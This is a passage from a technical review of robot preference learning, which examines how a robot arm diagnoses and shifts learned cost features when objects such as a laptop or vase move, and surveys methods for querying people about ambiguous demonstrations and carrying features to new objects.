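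The vase feature still adds up to zero on both shifted paths, so its u*_Δ is zero and β_Δ is k / (2λ‖u_H‖²), the lowest value it can take for a push of this strength. The laptop feature falls by 1.53, and according to the paper, the smallest push with that effect equals the one the person gave. This makes the denominator zero, so the formula has no finite value, though Lourenço and colleagues call the result large.

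The paper doesn't report λ or the strength of the push. With the values from the previous section's illustration (seven joints, λ = 0.5 and a push whose squared size is 4), the vase feature has a β_Δ of 1.75. For the laptop feature, the formula divides 7 by 0, so β_Δ has no finite value.

In the model of the person, an infinite β means that the person acts perfectly, but a program still has to handle the infinite value. A small numerical error can also make β_Δ negative. If the search for the smallest push stops a little early and returns a squared size of 4.001, the denominator is −0.001 and β_Δ is −7,000. A program that checks only whether β_Δ exceeds a threshold would reject the best possible match. Replacing any denominator below 0.01 with 0.01 avoids both problems and limits β_Δ to 700 in this example.

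The robot must also test the features one at a time. If it looked for the smallest push that reproduced both sums at once, it would again find the person's own push. It would then learn that its features explain the push, but not which feature does.

### What a high confidence can miss

For a small push, the formula has a simpler form. A feature's sum then changes almost in proportion to the push, and the smallest push with a given effect lies along the direction in which the sum changes fastest. Let ω be the angle between the person's push and the direction in which the sum falls fastest. The squared size of u*_Δ is ‖u_H‖² cos² ω, and therefore

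β_Δ = k / (2λ‖u_H‖² sin² ω)

With the same illustrative values as above, this gives:

| Angle ω | β_Δ |
|---|---|
| 0° | infinite |
| 10° | 58 |
| 30° | 7 |
| 45° | 3.5 |
| 90° | 1.75 |
| 180° | infinite |

At 180 degrees, the person pushes the cup straight towards the laptop, and the confidence is as high as for a push straight away from it. This is because the formula measures only how efficiently the push changed the feature. The direction and size of the change don't matter, as long as the feature changed.

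This can attach a feature to the wrong object. Suppose the robot has a separate feature for each object, both with a radius of 0.3 metres, and the vase stood at (0.65, 0.00) in training, 25 centimetres from the laptop. The laptop then moves, and the person pushes the cup as in the first example. Between the shifted points (0.50, 0.00) and (0.60, 0.00), the laptop feature falls from 0.2 to 0.1, but the vase feature rises from 0.15 to 0.25 because the shifted push leads straight towards the vase's position. Both features have an infinite β_Δ, so the algorithm moves both. The robot no longer avoids the vase, and it now avoids a second region centred 25 centimetres from the laptop, where there may be nothing.

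A designer can prevent this error by also requiring the feature's sum to fall by some minimum amount. If the cost function has positive weights, an intended push should lower the feature that explains it. The laptop feature in the simulation would pass this check. The vase feature caused no trouble there because, as Lourenço and colleagues note, the vase was far from all four paths.

The order of the calculation also matters, because the displacement is a distance on the table, while a push consists of torques that bend the path joint by joint. Suppose a single shoulder joint moves the hand sideways, and the laptop's old spot was twice as far from the shoulder as its new one. The same turn of the joint moves the hand twice as far at the old spot, so a push half as strong would have had the same effect. That weaker push has a squared size of 1 instead of 4, and β_Δ drops to 2.3 for a feature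 that fits perfectly. If the old spot was half as far from the shoulder as the new one, the push would have to be twice as strong, so its squared size is 16 and β_Δ is negative.

Bobu and colleagues could rule out negative values in their original estimate because the person's own push always meets the condition, so the smallest push that meets it cannot be larger. The same argument holds if the program bends the path in the arm's real posture and then shifts the result, but not if it shifts the path first and then bends it in another posture. The printed formula treats both operations as addition, so the two orders look the same.

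The diagnosis also assumes that each correction concerns a single feature. After a diagonal push like the one in the previous section, which also lowered the cup, the laptop feature has a β_Δ of only 3.5. That may fall below the threshold, in which case the robot asks to be taught a feature it has already learned.

### Moving the feature

After the diagnosis, the robot needs values of the laptop feature for the new arrangement. Let x̃ be the position of the end effector, õ the laptop's new position and o its old one. If only the position relative to the laptop matters, the value at x̃ should equal the value that the network learned for the same relative position in training. That position was o + (x̃ − õ), which equals x̃ + Δ. Hence

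φ̃(x̃, õ) = φ(x̃ + Δ, o)

The robot converts each hand position to where it would have been in the training arrangement, then gives the network that position along with the object positions from training.

Lourenço and colleagues print a different relation as their equation 12:

φ̃(R̃, õ¹, …, õᴺ) ← φ(R, o¹ − Δ₁, …, oᴺ − Δ_N)

They define Δ₁ as o¹ − õ¹, so o¹ − Δ₁ is õ¹, the new position. As printed, the equation gives the network the new object positions, although the text describes the calculation as if the object had stayed where it was in training. The derivation above gives õ¹ + Δ₁ instead, which equals o¹:

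φ̃(R̃, õ¹, …, õᴺ) ← φ(R, õ¹ + Δ₁, …, õᴺ + Δ_N)

R̃ is the arm's actual posture, and R is a posture with the end effector at x̃ + Δ. The minus sign would be correct if Δ meant the new position minus the old one and the positions on the right-hand side were the new ones. The mistake is probably only in the notation, because the sum of 20.13 shows that the simulation did shift the paths onto the region where the laptop feature was high.

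Anyone who programs the equation as printed will still get wrong values. The single network unit from the second section, z = x + v · x_L + b, shows how. The laptop moves from 0.40 to 0.10, so Δ is 0.30. When the hand is above the laptop at 0.10, the robot looks it up at 0.40, and z should be zero:

| v | b | z with the old laptop position | z with the new laptop position |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
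| 0 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.30 |

All three units are correct when given the laptop's old position, so it no longer matters which one training produced. Given the new position, only the unit that ignores the laptop's coordinate is correct.

The first unit already follows the laptop. Given the real positions, 0.10 for both the hand and the laptop, z is zero and nothing needs repair. But in step 2, Lourenço and colleagues have the robot plan with the objects' old positions, which ties even this unit to fixed places. A robot that has learned a feature with the laptop in several positions should therefore try the current positions first, and start the diagnosis only if the confidence is still low.

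The network's input also includes the arm's joints, which the algorithm adjusts using inverse kinematics, the calculation of joint angles that put the end effector (the hand) in a required position. The base of the arm stays fixed, the end effector moves by Δ, and a standard program finds values for the joints in between.

An arm with seven joints can usually reach the same hand position and orientation with its elbow in many different places. If the network learned to use the elbow's position, its output depends on which elbow position the program picks. For a feature that concerns only the hand, training the network on the hand's coordinates alone is safer.

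Sometimes the arm cannot reach the old position that corresponds to a new one. Suppose the arm reaches 90 centimetres from its base, and the laptop stood 70 centimetres from the base during the lessons but has since been moved to 40. A cup 25 centimetres beyond the laptop is now at 65 centimetres, which the arm can easily reach, but the corresponding old position is at 95. The arm could not have been there during the lessons, so the network has no reliable value for that position, even if the programmer leaves out the joints.

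The displacement also records only where an object is, not which way it faces. The proxemics feature of Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues reached three times as far in front of a person as to the sides. If the person turns round on the spot, Δ is zero, so the algorithm does not shift the feature.

### The weight after the repair

In step 8, the robot uses the push a second time, to update the weights. With the laptop feature moved, the sums are now 20.13 on the planned path and 18.6 on the corrected one. If the laptop weight is 1, the step size is 0.1, and the robot fully trusts the push, the weight rises to 1.15.

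This increase is questionable because the robot planned its path without accounting for the laptop's new position. The person would have pushed even if the old weight was right. The update rule uses an approximation around the planned path, which Bobu and colleagues describe as the robot's best guess at the optimal path. After the feature is moved, that path is no longer the best guess. The robot could instead plan again with the moved feature and the old weight, and change the weight only if the person pushes again.

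Knowing which object a feature follows can prevent many later corrections. If the laptop moves to a third place, the robot needs only the laptop's new displacement from its training position, and can shift the feature before anyone has to push the robot.

### Moving against copying

Shifting a feature to the laptop's new position also removes it from the old one. In the example from the introduction, the vase was on the laptop during the lessons. Suppose the person worries about both objects, because the vase is an heirloom that a swinging arm could knock over. A push near the laptop shows that the feature applies to the laptop, but it provides no evidence about the vase. The algorithm still moves the whole feature to the laptop, so the robot's next path may go right past the vase.

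When the person then pushes the arm away from the vase, the robot's confidence is low again. The vase has not moved, so the robot has no displacement to try, and the moved feature has replaced the original. The robot therefore asks the person to teach it a preference it had already learned.

For another purpose, Lourenço and colleagues also describe a way to copy a feature. If a second laptop appears on the table, their equation 13 leaves the existing feature in place and adds a shifted version as a new feature. (It has the same slip in the object positions as equation 12.) The robot could do the same when an object has moved. With the laptop at its new position and the vase still at the old one, the values 10 centimetres from each object would be:

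| | Near the laptop | Near the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Person cares about the laptop only | 0.2 | 0 |
| Person cares about both | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Robot moves the feature | 0.2 | 0 |
| Robot copies the feature | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The robot should move the feature in the first case and copy it in the second. Copying by mistake makes the robot take an unnecessary detour around the vase, while moving by mistake may make it break the vase. Copying by mistake is also easier to correct, because the original and the copy have separate weights, and the person can lower the original's weight by pushing the arm into the avoided region. If each push raises that feature's sum by 2 and the step size is 0.1, the weight falls from 1 to zero in five pushes.

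Few people will push an arm five times to get rid of a harmless detour, so unneeded copies will tend to stay. They cause trouble if somebody puts the vase back on the laptop, because both versions respond there and the robot counts the preference twice. They also increase the number of features that a later push can match by accident. This is a milder form of the growth that Lourenço and colleagues object to in robots that learn a new feature after every rearrangement. If each copy belongs to an object and moves with it, four features and five objects can produce at most 20 versions, however often somebody rearranges the objects.

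A copied feature should start with the weight of the original, because the person has already taught the robot how much the preference matters. If the robot instead started every new feature with a weight of zero, the copied laptop feature would have a weight of only 0.15 after the push in the simulation.

Copying the feature is therefore better when something still stands in the old place and the person may care about it. If only bare table remains where the laptop was, moving the feature is usually enough, unless the person was protecting the place itself, such as a child's seat.

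The vase example becomes harder if the person taught two features while the objects stood together, one meant for the laptop and one for the vase. The two features have the same values, so they explain the push near the laptop equally well. The algorithm moves every feature that passes the test, so both end up on the laptop. Comparing their confidences would not help, because these are also equal.

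### Several moved objects

The published procedure deals with one moved object, and Lourenço and colleagues suggest repeating it for others. Repeating it literally will lead to unnecessary questions. Suppose the vase and the laptop have both moved, the person pushes near the laptop, and the program tests the vase's displacement first. No feature fits, so the program asks for lessons, although the laptop's displacement would have matched. The program should test every displacement before asking for lessons.

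The robot can tell apart objects that stood together in training if their displacements differ. Suppose the laptop is now at (0.00, 0.40), the vase at (0.00, −0.40) and the cup at (0.10, 0.40). The laptop's displacement takes the cup to (0.50, 0.00), inside the avoided region, and the vase's takes it to (0.50, 0.80), far outside it. The feature therefore matches the laptop. If both objects had moved to the same new place, their displacements would be equal and the robot could not choose between them, but this would do no harm until the objects separated.

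Sometimes the robot doesn't know which object moved, or a new object appears that may or may not resemble an old one. Lourenço and colleagues propose trying the displacement from each training object in turn until one fits. In their example, a robot encounters a mobile phone for the first time and treats it like the computer until a correction contradicts that match. They also suggest giving each possible match a probability.

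This search creates more chances for error. Four features and five objects give 20 combinations to test for a single push. If only one is right and each wrong one has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one wrong combination passes is about 62 per cent. The robot should therefore compare all the combinations rather than stop at the first that fits.

The best threshold for β_Δ may also depend on whether the robot moves features or copies them. Lourenço and colleagues suggest a higher threshold where safety is critical. This makes sense if the robot moves features, since each false match removes protection somewhere. If the robot copies them, a false match only causes a detour, while a missed match leaves an object unprotected until the person teaches a new feature, so a lower threshold may be safer.

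### Features that depend on two objects

Lourenço and colleagues state that their method also works for features that involve several objects, such as one object being above, near or in line with another. They again use the example of the vase on the laptop. When the vase moves away, "above" no longer applies, so the person has no reason to push near the vase, and the feature stays as it is. The person's corrections at the old position will teach the robot to give the feature a small weight.

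The first part holds if the person stops caring once the objects are apart. The drawback of the second part is that when somebody puts the vase back on the laptop, the preference applies again but its weight is now small, so the person has to teach it a second time.

A preference can also persist in a different form after an object moves. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues taught a feature for the space between two objects. Suppose one object stays at 0.00 on a line and the other moves from 0.40 to 0.80. The middle of the space moves from 0.20 to 0.40. If the robot leaves the feature in place, it stays centred on 0.20, and if the robot shifts it with the moved object, it is centred on 0.60. Both are wrong because the feature has to stretch to cover the wider space, and a single displacement only shifts it.

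### The evidence

Lourenço and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated scene in which a black rectangle represented the laptop and a white cube represented the vase. The laptop feature covered a large area in the centre of the table, and the vase feature covered a smaller area in the bottom left corner. The network for each feature received the positions of both objects, so the robot had no advance information about which object each feature belonged to.

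The result shows that the calculation can pick the right feature from two when their regions are far apart. The paper reports no repeated runs and no values of β or β_Δ. It also contains no comparison with a robot that learns a new feature after each unexplained push, so the claimed advantage over that method is argued but not tested. A picture shows the laptop feature's values around the new and old positions after the repair. Lourenço and colleagues conclude that the robot will succeed on its next task near either position, but they report no measurements of such a task.

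The experiment left out two important cases. The vase and the laptop stood apart during training, so it did not test the case from the introduction, where one object had stood on the other. It also did not include anyone pushing the arm for a reason that the robot had no feature for. The simulation therefore tested only one of the two diagnoses, and does not show how often the robot would move an old feature when it needed a new one.

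The conference paper promises an extended version with more complex examples, implementation details and videos, which it omits for lack of space. The closest thing to it seems to be the first author's doctoral thesis, Lourenço (2023), *Learning from Interactions*, whose fourth part presents the same framework. MIT's *Publications* page for Bobu, a co-author, runs to 2024 and lists the conference paper but no extended version. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the algorithm on a real robot arm since.

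The conference paper leaves some problems to later work. The robot may have learned a feature wrongly from too little data. Moving that feature also moves its errors, and the diagnosis may fail because even the shifted paths have the wrong values. Several features may also explain a push equally well. For this problem, Lourenço and colleagues consider letting the robot ask the person questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) develops a method for doing so.

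## Asking the person what the feedback left undetermined

When several features explain a push equally well, the person could often resolve the ambiguity in a few words, but the robot first has to work out what to ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* presents Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), which compares the person's demonstrations with one another to look for gaps in what they have taught.

Suppose someone shows the robot several times how to carry a cup across a table. The cup is upright every time, but it passes 15 centimetres from the laptop in one demonstration and 50 in another. The person may not mind how close the cup comes, or may have been concentrating on keeping it level, and the demonstrations would look the same either way.

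### Variation between demonstrations

ASQ gives the noisily rational model a separate β for each feature. In reward form, the probability of a path is

P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ Φᵢ(ξ))

The weight θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i, and βᵢ is how consistently they attended to it while demonstrating. If βᵢ is zero, the demonstrations are equally probable under every value of θᵢ, so they contain no information about it.

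The program detects inattention from the variance of each feature, which measures how far its values spread around their mean. For example, four demonstrations with average laptop distances of 28, 30, 30 and 32 centimetres have a variance of 2.7. Distances of 15, 25, 30 and 50 centimetres have the same mean but a variance of 217.

What counts as a large variance differs by feature, so the researchers simulated people attending to each possible combination of features, repeatedly drew ten demonstrations at a time, and recorded the variances. For each feature, they fitted one chi-squared distribution to the variances from simulated people who attended to it and another to the variances from those who did not.

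The program then compares every set of features that the person might have neglected by multiplying the set's prior probability by the probabilities of the observed variances given that set. Suppose the laptop's variance is nine times as probable if the person neglected the laptop as if they paid attention to it, while the variances of three other features are each four times as probable if the person paid attention to them. If all sets are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person neglected only the laptop is 0.9 × 0.8³, or 46 per cent, which is higher than for any other set.

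Features that nobody cares about also vary widely. To avoid pointless questions about features such as the distance to an apple, the researchers had a language model, GPT-5.2, judge which features matter for the task and excluded the rest.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the features vary independently, but the researchers acknowledge that features are often correlated. The vase on the laptop is an extreme case. If the person carefully avoids the laptop, the distances to both objects vary equally little, so ASQ classifies both features as well taught. It therefore generates no query, although the demonstrations haven't shown which object matters.

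### The question and the use of the answer

The robot tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations focused on that feature. It keeps the old demonstrations but sets β differently for the two groups. In the new ones, β is high for the named feature and low for the others, and in the old ones this is reversed. The old demonstrations therefore mainly determine the weight on the cup's angle, and the new ones mainly determine the weight on the laptop. Without this distinction, someone who tilted the cup while thinking only about the laptop would also teach the robot that tilting is acceptable.

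The person's answer changes only the weights, so it cannot fix a laptop feature that is still tied to the laptop's old position. ASQ may well ask about the laptop in that case, because demonstrations that carefully avoid its new position may pass the old one at varying distances. If the robot asks about something the person has just carefully demonstrated, the feature itself may be wrong.

### Tests with simulated and real people

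In the main simulation, an arm with seven joints carried a cup. The four relevant features were the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table, and the cup's angle. A simulated person ignored one or two of these features in ten initial demonstrations, then provided at most five more demonstrations on whatever the program named. The researchers scored each learned reward by averaging the true reward of the 20 test paths it ranked highest.

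The experiments compared ASQ with three other programs. Two asked about random features, one choosing new features for every demonstration and the other using the same ones throughout. The third was given the features the person had neglected. When the person had neglected one feature, ASQ beat both random programs for each of the four features and came close to the third program. When the person had neglected two, ASQ still beat the random programs, though its lead varied from pair to pair. When the person had neglected only the height above the table, the first demonstrations already led to a high score, because paths that were good on the other three features tended to be good on height too.

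The researchers then added four distractor features, the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. After the language model filtered the features, ASQ did at least as well as the random programs for every neglected feature and every pair. The paper reports these results as curves and does not state the size of the gains.

All the features were formulas, so none could track the wrong object. The same was true in a smaller test on a five-by-five grid, where the obstacle's position varied and ASQ again matched the program that had the answer.

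Twelve people then guided a real arm. They heard all four goals in advance and gave three demonstrations per task under each of three conditions: the robot asked for a demonstration without explanation, first showed the path it would take, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Naming the feature raised the normalised reward by 0.021 on average, while the unexplained request lowered it by 0.018 and showing the path by 0.016.

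This gain depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. When the researchers pooled old and new demonstrations without separate values of β, even demonstrations given after an explanation lowered the reward, by 0.017. When they used separate values in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Asking seems to help mainly because the robot then knows what the person was attending to. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show what happens after a wrong diagnosis.

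The explanations did not significantly reduce the participants' workload. Five people preferred them, five preferred seeing the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance.

Some participants also misunderstood the question. When the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people moved the cup as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than before. The standard deviation of that feature across participants rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 with it. The researchers suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour along with the feature's name.

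### Comparisons instead of more demonstrations

Someone who neglected the laptop in the first demonstrations may find it hard to do better in later ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) therefore has the robot show the person two paths and ask which is better. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses the pair of paths whose comparison should most reduce its remaining uncertainty.

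The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. It then models the person's answer as depending only on that feature. If the feature is the distance to the laptop and the two paths being compared are equally good on it, the robot learns nothing from the answer.

In simulation, correcting the starting assumptions raised the score by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, compared with a standard program that trusted the flawed demonstrations. In a study of 12 people who answered ten questions per task, both the corrected assumptions and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward.

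Comparisons were physically much easier than guiding an arm. Participants rated the physical demand of comparisons at 3.8 on a standard workload questionnaire, and a separate group rated that of demonstrations at 31.7. Overall workload did not differ significantly.

Focusing on one feature for too long can make the learned reward worse. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward improved over the first few explained questions and then declined. The robot kept learning about the named feature but received no information about how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot becomes more certain, but they have not yet tested this.

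### Asking which change should not matter

An earlier method asked its questions only after a failure. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, studied policies, which are functions that go directly from camera images to actions without a separate cost. In their example, a robot has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs, and crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The method then has four steps:

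1. The person demonstrates the task once in the new scene.
2. The program edits the image of the scene and looks for the smallest number of changes that would make the robot act as the person did. Here it finds that the robot would have succeeded with a ceramic mug.
3. It shows the person the failure and the imagined success, called a counterfactual demonstration, and asks whether the mug's material should matter.
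4. If the answer is no, the program copies the person's demonstration with the mug in every known material and retrains the robot on the copies.

The question in step 3 is necessary because the program can find out what confused the robot but not what the person wants. For example, someone who thinks of the glass object as a cup rather than a mug would want the material to matter.

People found it hard to diagnose the robot's failures without help. In a pilot study, none of five participants identified the relevant concepts better than chance. Some listed too many, to be safe, while others did not imagine how the scene might change. In the main study, 20 people gave 240 responses about failures in two grid-like worlds and a simulated tabletop task. They first saw only the failure. Seeing the counterfactual as well made them significantly more accurate in all three domains (p < 0.001). The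 improvement was greatest in the tabletop task, where objects could have 29 shapes and 81 colours. Policies retrained with the more accurate answers learned more efficiently.

When a change should have mattered for the stated task, participants recognised this 79 per cent of the time. In the other 21 per cent of cases, their answer would have taught the robot to ignore something important. The counterfactuals were based on demonstrations by a program that performed the task perfectly, so the study does not measure the effect of clumsy demonstrations.

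Peng and colleagues included moved objects only as a case that the method could not explain. In both grid-like worlds, some failures occurred because an object was in a new place. The program could edit colours and add or remove objects but not move them, so it had no counterfactual to show, and the correct response was that none of the listed concepts was responsible. Adding location to the list would not be enough, because the copies reuse the person's actions, and those actions are wrong once the mug is somewhere else.

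More recent work asks for the reason behind a choice. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, consider a person who always chooses a large red box over a small blue one. The robot cannot tell whether size or colour matters, so the person adds a short reason, such as that the robot picked up the large box. A language model turns the reason into a direction ψ in the space where the program represents movements, and the program splits each movement φ into a part along ψ and a remainder:

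φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Training then requires the part along ψ to explain the choice and discourages the remainder from explaining it. After the researchers swapped the colours, the learned rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines'.

In the vase and laptop example, a person might give the reason "because it stays away from the laptop," which identifies the right object. But if the vase is always beside the laptop during training, the network can still compute the part along ψ from the vase's coordinates.

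### When the importance of a feature depends on the circumstances

A feature can follow the right object and still have the wrong effect. Distance to a stove matters when the stove is hot but hardly matters when it is off. A fixed weight on distance cannot express this difference, and a robot might mistake the change for a new preference in the person. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) separately represents how much a person values safety compared with, say, efficiency, and how relevant the stove's distance is to safety at the moment.

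They do this by adding a network that takes in the original feature and the whole state and returns a new value between 0 and 1, called a calibrated feature. The reward is then a weighted sum of calibrated features. In their simulations, the value they wanted the network to learn for the stove was

φ′ = (d + 1)² + 2(h − 1)² − 3

where d is the distance and h the heat, both on a scale from 0 to 1. They limited the result to between 0 and 1, and set it to 1 whenever the stove was off. A high value is good here:

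| Heat h | φ′ at d = 0.5 | φ′ at d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 |

When the stove is off, moving away from it gains nothing, no matter how much weight the person puts on the stove. When the stove is at half heat, moving from 0.5 to 0.8 gains 0.74 times that weight. Two people who value safety differently can therefore share the same calibrated feature but have different weights.

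To teach the network, the person looks at two states and says in which one the robot better respects the distance to the stove, given the circumstances. They can also call the states equal, and should do so if the stove is off in both, even if the hand is much closer in one. The program trains the network on these answers with almost the same loss it uses for pairs of states from a feature trace. It learns the weights separately, by asking which of two states the person prefers overall.

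Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method with simulated arms carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. They used 100 contextual questions for training when the circumstances affected one feature, and 300 when they affected all three. The baselines had the same number of training questions but used them to learn general preferences, without treating the circumstances separately. Across both settings, after five further questions about a new preference, the rewards built on calibrated features correctly ranked 3.9 to 14.9 percentage points more test pairs than the best baseline. The largest gain, from 65.3 to 80.2 per cent, was for the stove's heat in the block task.

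Twelve people then taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how heat should affect its distance from a stove. They rated the results on a scale from 4 to 28. The original features scored 12.3 on average, and calibrated features scored 19.4 after 25 questions, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. People's preferences differed considerably. One participant wanted the hand to stay further from a hotter stove, except when it held a spatula.

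In the simulations, the network often failed to learn that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off. The questions used random heat values between 0 and 1, so the stove was almost never completely off. In the study with people, the researchers used a few fixed heat levels, including zero, and did not observe this failure.

The network received the coordinates of the laptop, stove and person, but these never changed during training, so the effect of moving any of them is unpredictable. A designer could give the network only the original feature and the relevant circumstances, such as the heat or how full the cup is. The calibrated feature would then adjust to a moved stove at least as well as the original.

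### What each method asks and repairs

| | Question | When | Effort | Error it repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robots That Know What to Ask* | How should I handle this feature? | After the first demonstrations | Three demonstrations of about 17 seconds each in the study | A weight that the person neglected to teach |
| Peng and colleagues | Should this change matter? | After a failure in a new scene | One demonstration and an answer | A reaction to an irrelevant difference |
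| Forsey-Smerek and colleagues | In which state does the robot better respect this feature? | Before learning the weights | 100 comparisons, expected to take 8 to 10 minutes | An importance that ignores the circumstances |

None of the three fixes a robot that keeps avoiding the laptop's old spot. But asking the person about the objects can prevent that error, or show which object an existing feature should follow.

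### Questions about the vase and the laptop

Suppose the vase stood on the laptop during the lessons, and the robot again considers the laptop, vase and spot candidates equally likely. A question's value can be measured in bits, where one bit is what an answer provides if it decides between two equally likely possibilities. Deciding among all three takes 1.58 bits. If the person answers without error, and chooses at random when neither option comes near what they care about, four possible questions have these values:

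| Scene in the question | Question | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing moved | Should the cup pass at 10 or 25 cm? | 0 |
| Only the laptop moved | Is it better to pass near the laptop or near the vase? | 0.92 |
| Both moved to different places | Is it better to pass near the laptop or near the vase? | 0.67 |
| Both moved to different places | Which is worst: near the laptop, the vase or the old spot? | 1.58 |

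The first question and a request for more demonstrations with nothing moved are both useless, because all three candidates predict the same answer. The second question shows which of the three the person cares about if they choose the path near the vase. If they choose the path near the laptop, they may be protecting either the vase or the spot beneath it. The last question always distinguishes the three, provided the person cares about only one of them.

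If the vase is an heirloom, the person may care about both objects. Asking about the laptop, the vase and the spot one at a time is then better. A language model might guess that coffee harms laptops more than vases, but it would not know that the vase is an heirloom.

The robot can ask these questions without anyone rearranging the table. Merker and colleagues showed their paths in a simulation because carrying out arbitrary paths on a real arm would have been unsafe. A simulated laptop is also easy to move. Their program would still need the three candidates added to its list of features and pictures of other arrangements added to its options.

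The program also has to use the person's answer to change the feature. If the person says that the vase doesn't matter, the program can copy every feature trace with the vase's coordinates changed, much as Peng and colleagues copied demonstrations with different colours. Ten traces with 20 vase positions each make 200 traces, and a feature that follows the vase no longer fits them. Removing the vase's coordinates from the network's inputs would be simpler, unless another part of the feature depends on them.

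Neither change separates the laptop from the spot beneath it. If the person confirms that the preference should move with the laptop, the program can also shift the laptop and the whole trace by the same amount. If the network's inputs include the arm's joints, this raises the same problems of posture and reach as shifting a learned feature.

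## Carrying a feature over to unseen objects and to camera images

To shift a feature, a robot needs to know the previous position of the object that the feature follows. A tablet that was absent during training has no previous position, so the robot cannot calculate its displacement. Lourenço and colleagues suggested treating a new object like each of the training objects in turn until one explains a correction, but this requires a person to push the robot's arm first.

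Amin and colleagues' method, GIFT, has a language model choose the matching training object in advance. It addresses two failures. First, a robot taught to keep coffee away from a laptop may learn to avoid laptops, although the person meant to keep liquids away from anything water could damage. Second, a robot that has learned the right preference may still return arbitrary values near a tablet, because its training never included one.

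### From an intent to a role for each object

GIFT works with a reward, so high values are good. It has five steps:

1. The program gives the language model GPT-4o pairs of paths through the same scene. One path in each pair is the person's demonstration, and the other is a path the person did not choose, such as the shortest one. The model receives numbers for each moment, such as the distances between named objects, with a description of what they measure.
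2. The model proposes three intents that could explain the difference, starting with the most probable. Its instructions tell it to name categories of objects instead of the objects themselves.
3. The model looks for what the relevant objects have in common and phrases it as a yes-or-no question, such as "is this a fruit?"
4. For each object in the new scene, the model names the training object with the same role, or marks the new object as a distractor. Several new objects may share a role.
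5. The program swaps the names, leaves all positions as they are, and scores the path with the old reward.

If f is the swap and R is the learned reward, the new reward of a path ξ′ is R(f(ξ′)), with R unchanged.

Suppose a tablet lies at (0.10, 0.20) and takes the laptop's role. A laptop feature with a radius of 0.3 metres then measures the distance from (0.10, 0.20), and returns 0.2 when the cup is 10 centimetres away. This works because the features in the experiments are formulas that contain the objects' positions. A learned feature tied to the laptop's training position would stay there even if the program gave the tablet the laptop's role. But assigning that role also defines a displacement, which is the laptop's training position minus the tablet's present one. A designer could therefore use GIFT to choose the object and the method of Lourenço and colleagues to shift the feature.

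### How general the intent should be

The same demonstrations can fit several intents, and the choice determines what the robot protects. Suppose the person kept coffee away from a laptop, and the new table holds a tablet, a paperback and an empty bowl:

| Inferred intent | Tablet | Paperback | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep drinks away from laptops | Distractor | Distractor | Distractor |
| Keep liquids away from electronics | Laptop | Distractor | Distractor |
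| Keep liquids away from things that water damages | Laptop | Laptop | Distractor |
| Keep the cup away from objects | Laptop | Laptop | Laptop |

With the first intent, the robot may spill coffee on the tablet, and with the last, it makes detours around a bowl. The middle two are hard to tell apart, even for the researchers. Amin and colleagues define the true intent of their mug task as avoiding water-sensitive objects, but in their example of a good summary they write about water-sensitive electronics, which would leave the paperback unprotected.

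In a diagram of the method, the three candidate intents for packing a paintbrush and a canvas are to pack art supplies, to move objects, and to pack flat items. "Move objects" is too broad, and "pack flat items" names a trait the objects only happen to share. More varied demonstrations would help rule out such intents. For example, if a person keeps coffee away from a paperback as well as from electronics, an intent that covers only electronics no longer fits.

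Asking the model to name categories pushes it towards broad intents. This suits a person who cares about all electronics, but not one who worries only about a work laptop and doesn't mind drinking coffee over an old tablet.

GIFT also has no way to abstain when a match is uncertain. Under its instructions, the model marks an object as a distractor if it finds no strong match, so in the laptop task an object with an uncertain match loses its protection. GIFT repeats the mapping ten times but uses only the most frequent answer. If the paperback came out as a distractor in six of the ten runs, the robot could instead treat the split as a sign of doubt and ask the person.

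Amin and colleagues name the uncertain level of generality and the lack of abstention as limitations. A third limitation is that their program received the objects' names as text. A robot in a kitchen has to recognise the objects first, and if it mistakes the tablet for a chopping board, it will not protect the tablet even with a perfect intent.

### Four tasks with new objects

The simulated tests used an arm with seven joints and four tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping things away from a spill, packing a backpack, and storing things in a drawer. The training demonstrations covered several arrangements. The dataset contained more than 50 objects. The researchers tested each task with objects not used in its training, and also varied the objects' positions and where each movement started and ended.

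The researchers compared GIFT with three other ways of matching objects. One compared the numbers that a general-purpose image network computed from pictures of the objects. Another compared the objects' written descriptions. The third prompted the language model for matches without giving it an intent. The researchers then measured how often the resulting reward picked the path that the person would prefer, using 250 pairs of paths per scene.

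GIFT had the highest score in all four tasks. It beat the next best method by about 7 per cent for the mug and the spill, and by about 20 per cent for the backpack and the drawer. The mug task, where the lead was smaller, is the one most like the laptop example. Because the objects and their positions changed together, the scores do not isolate the effect of moving the objects.

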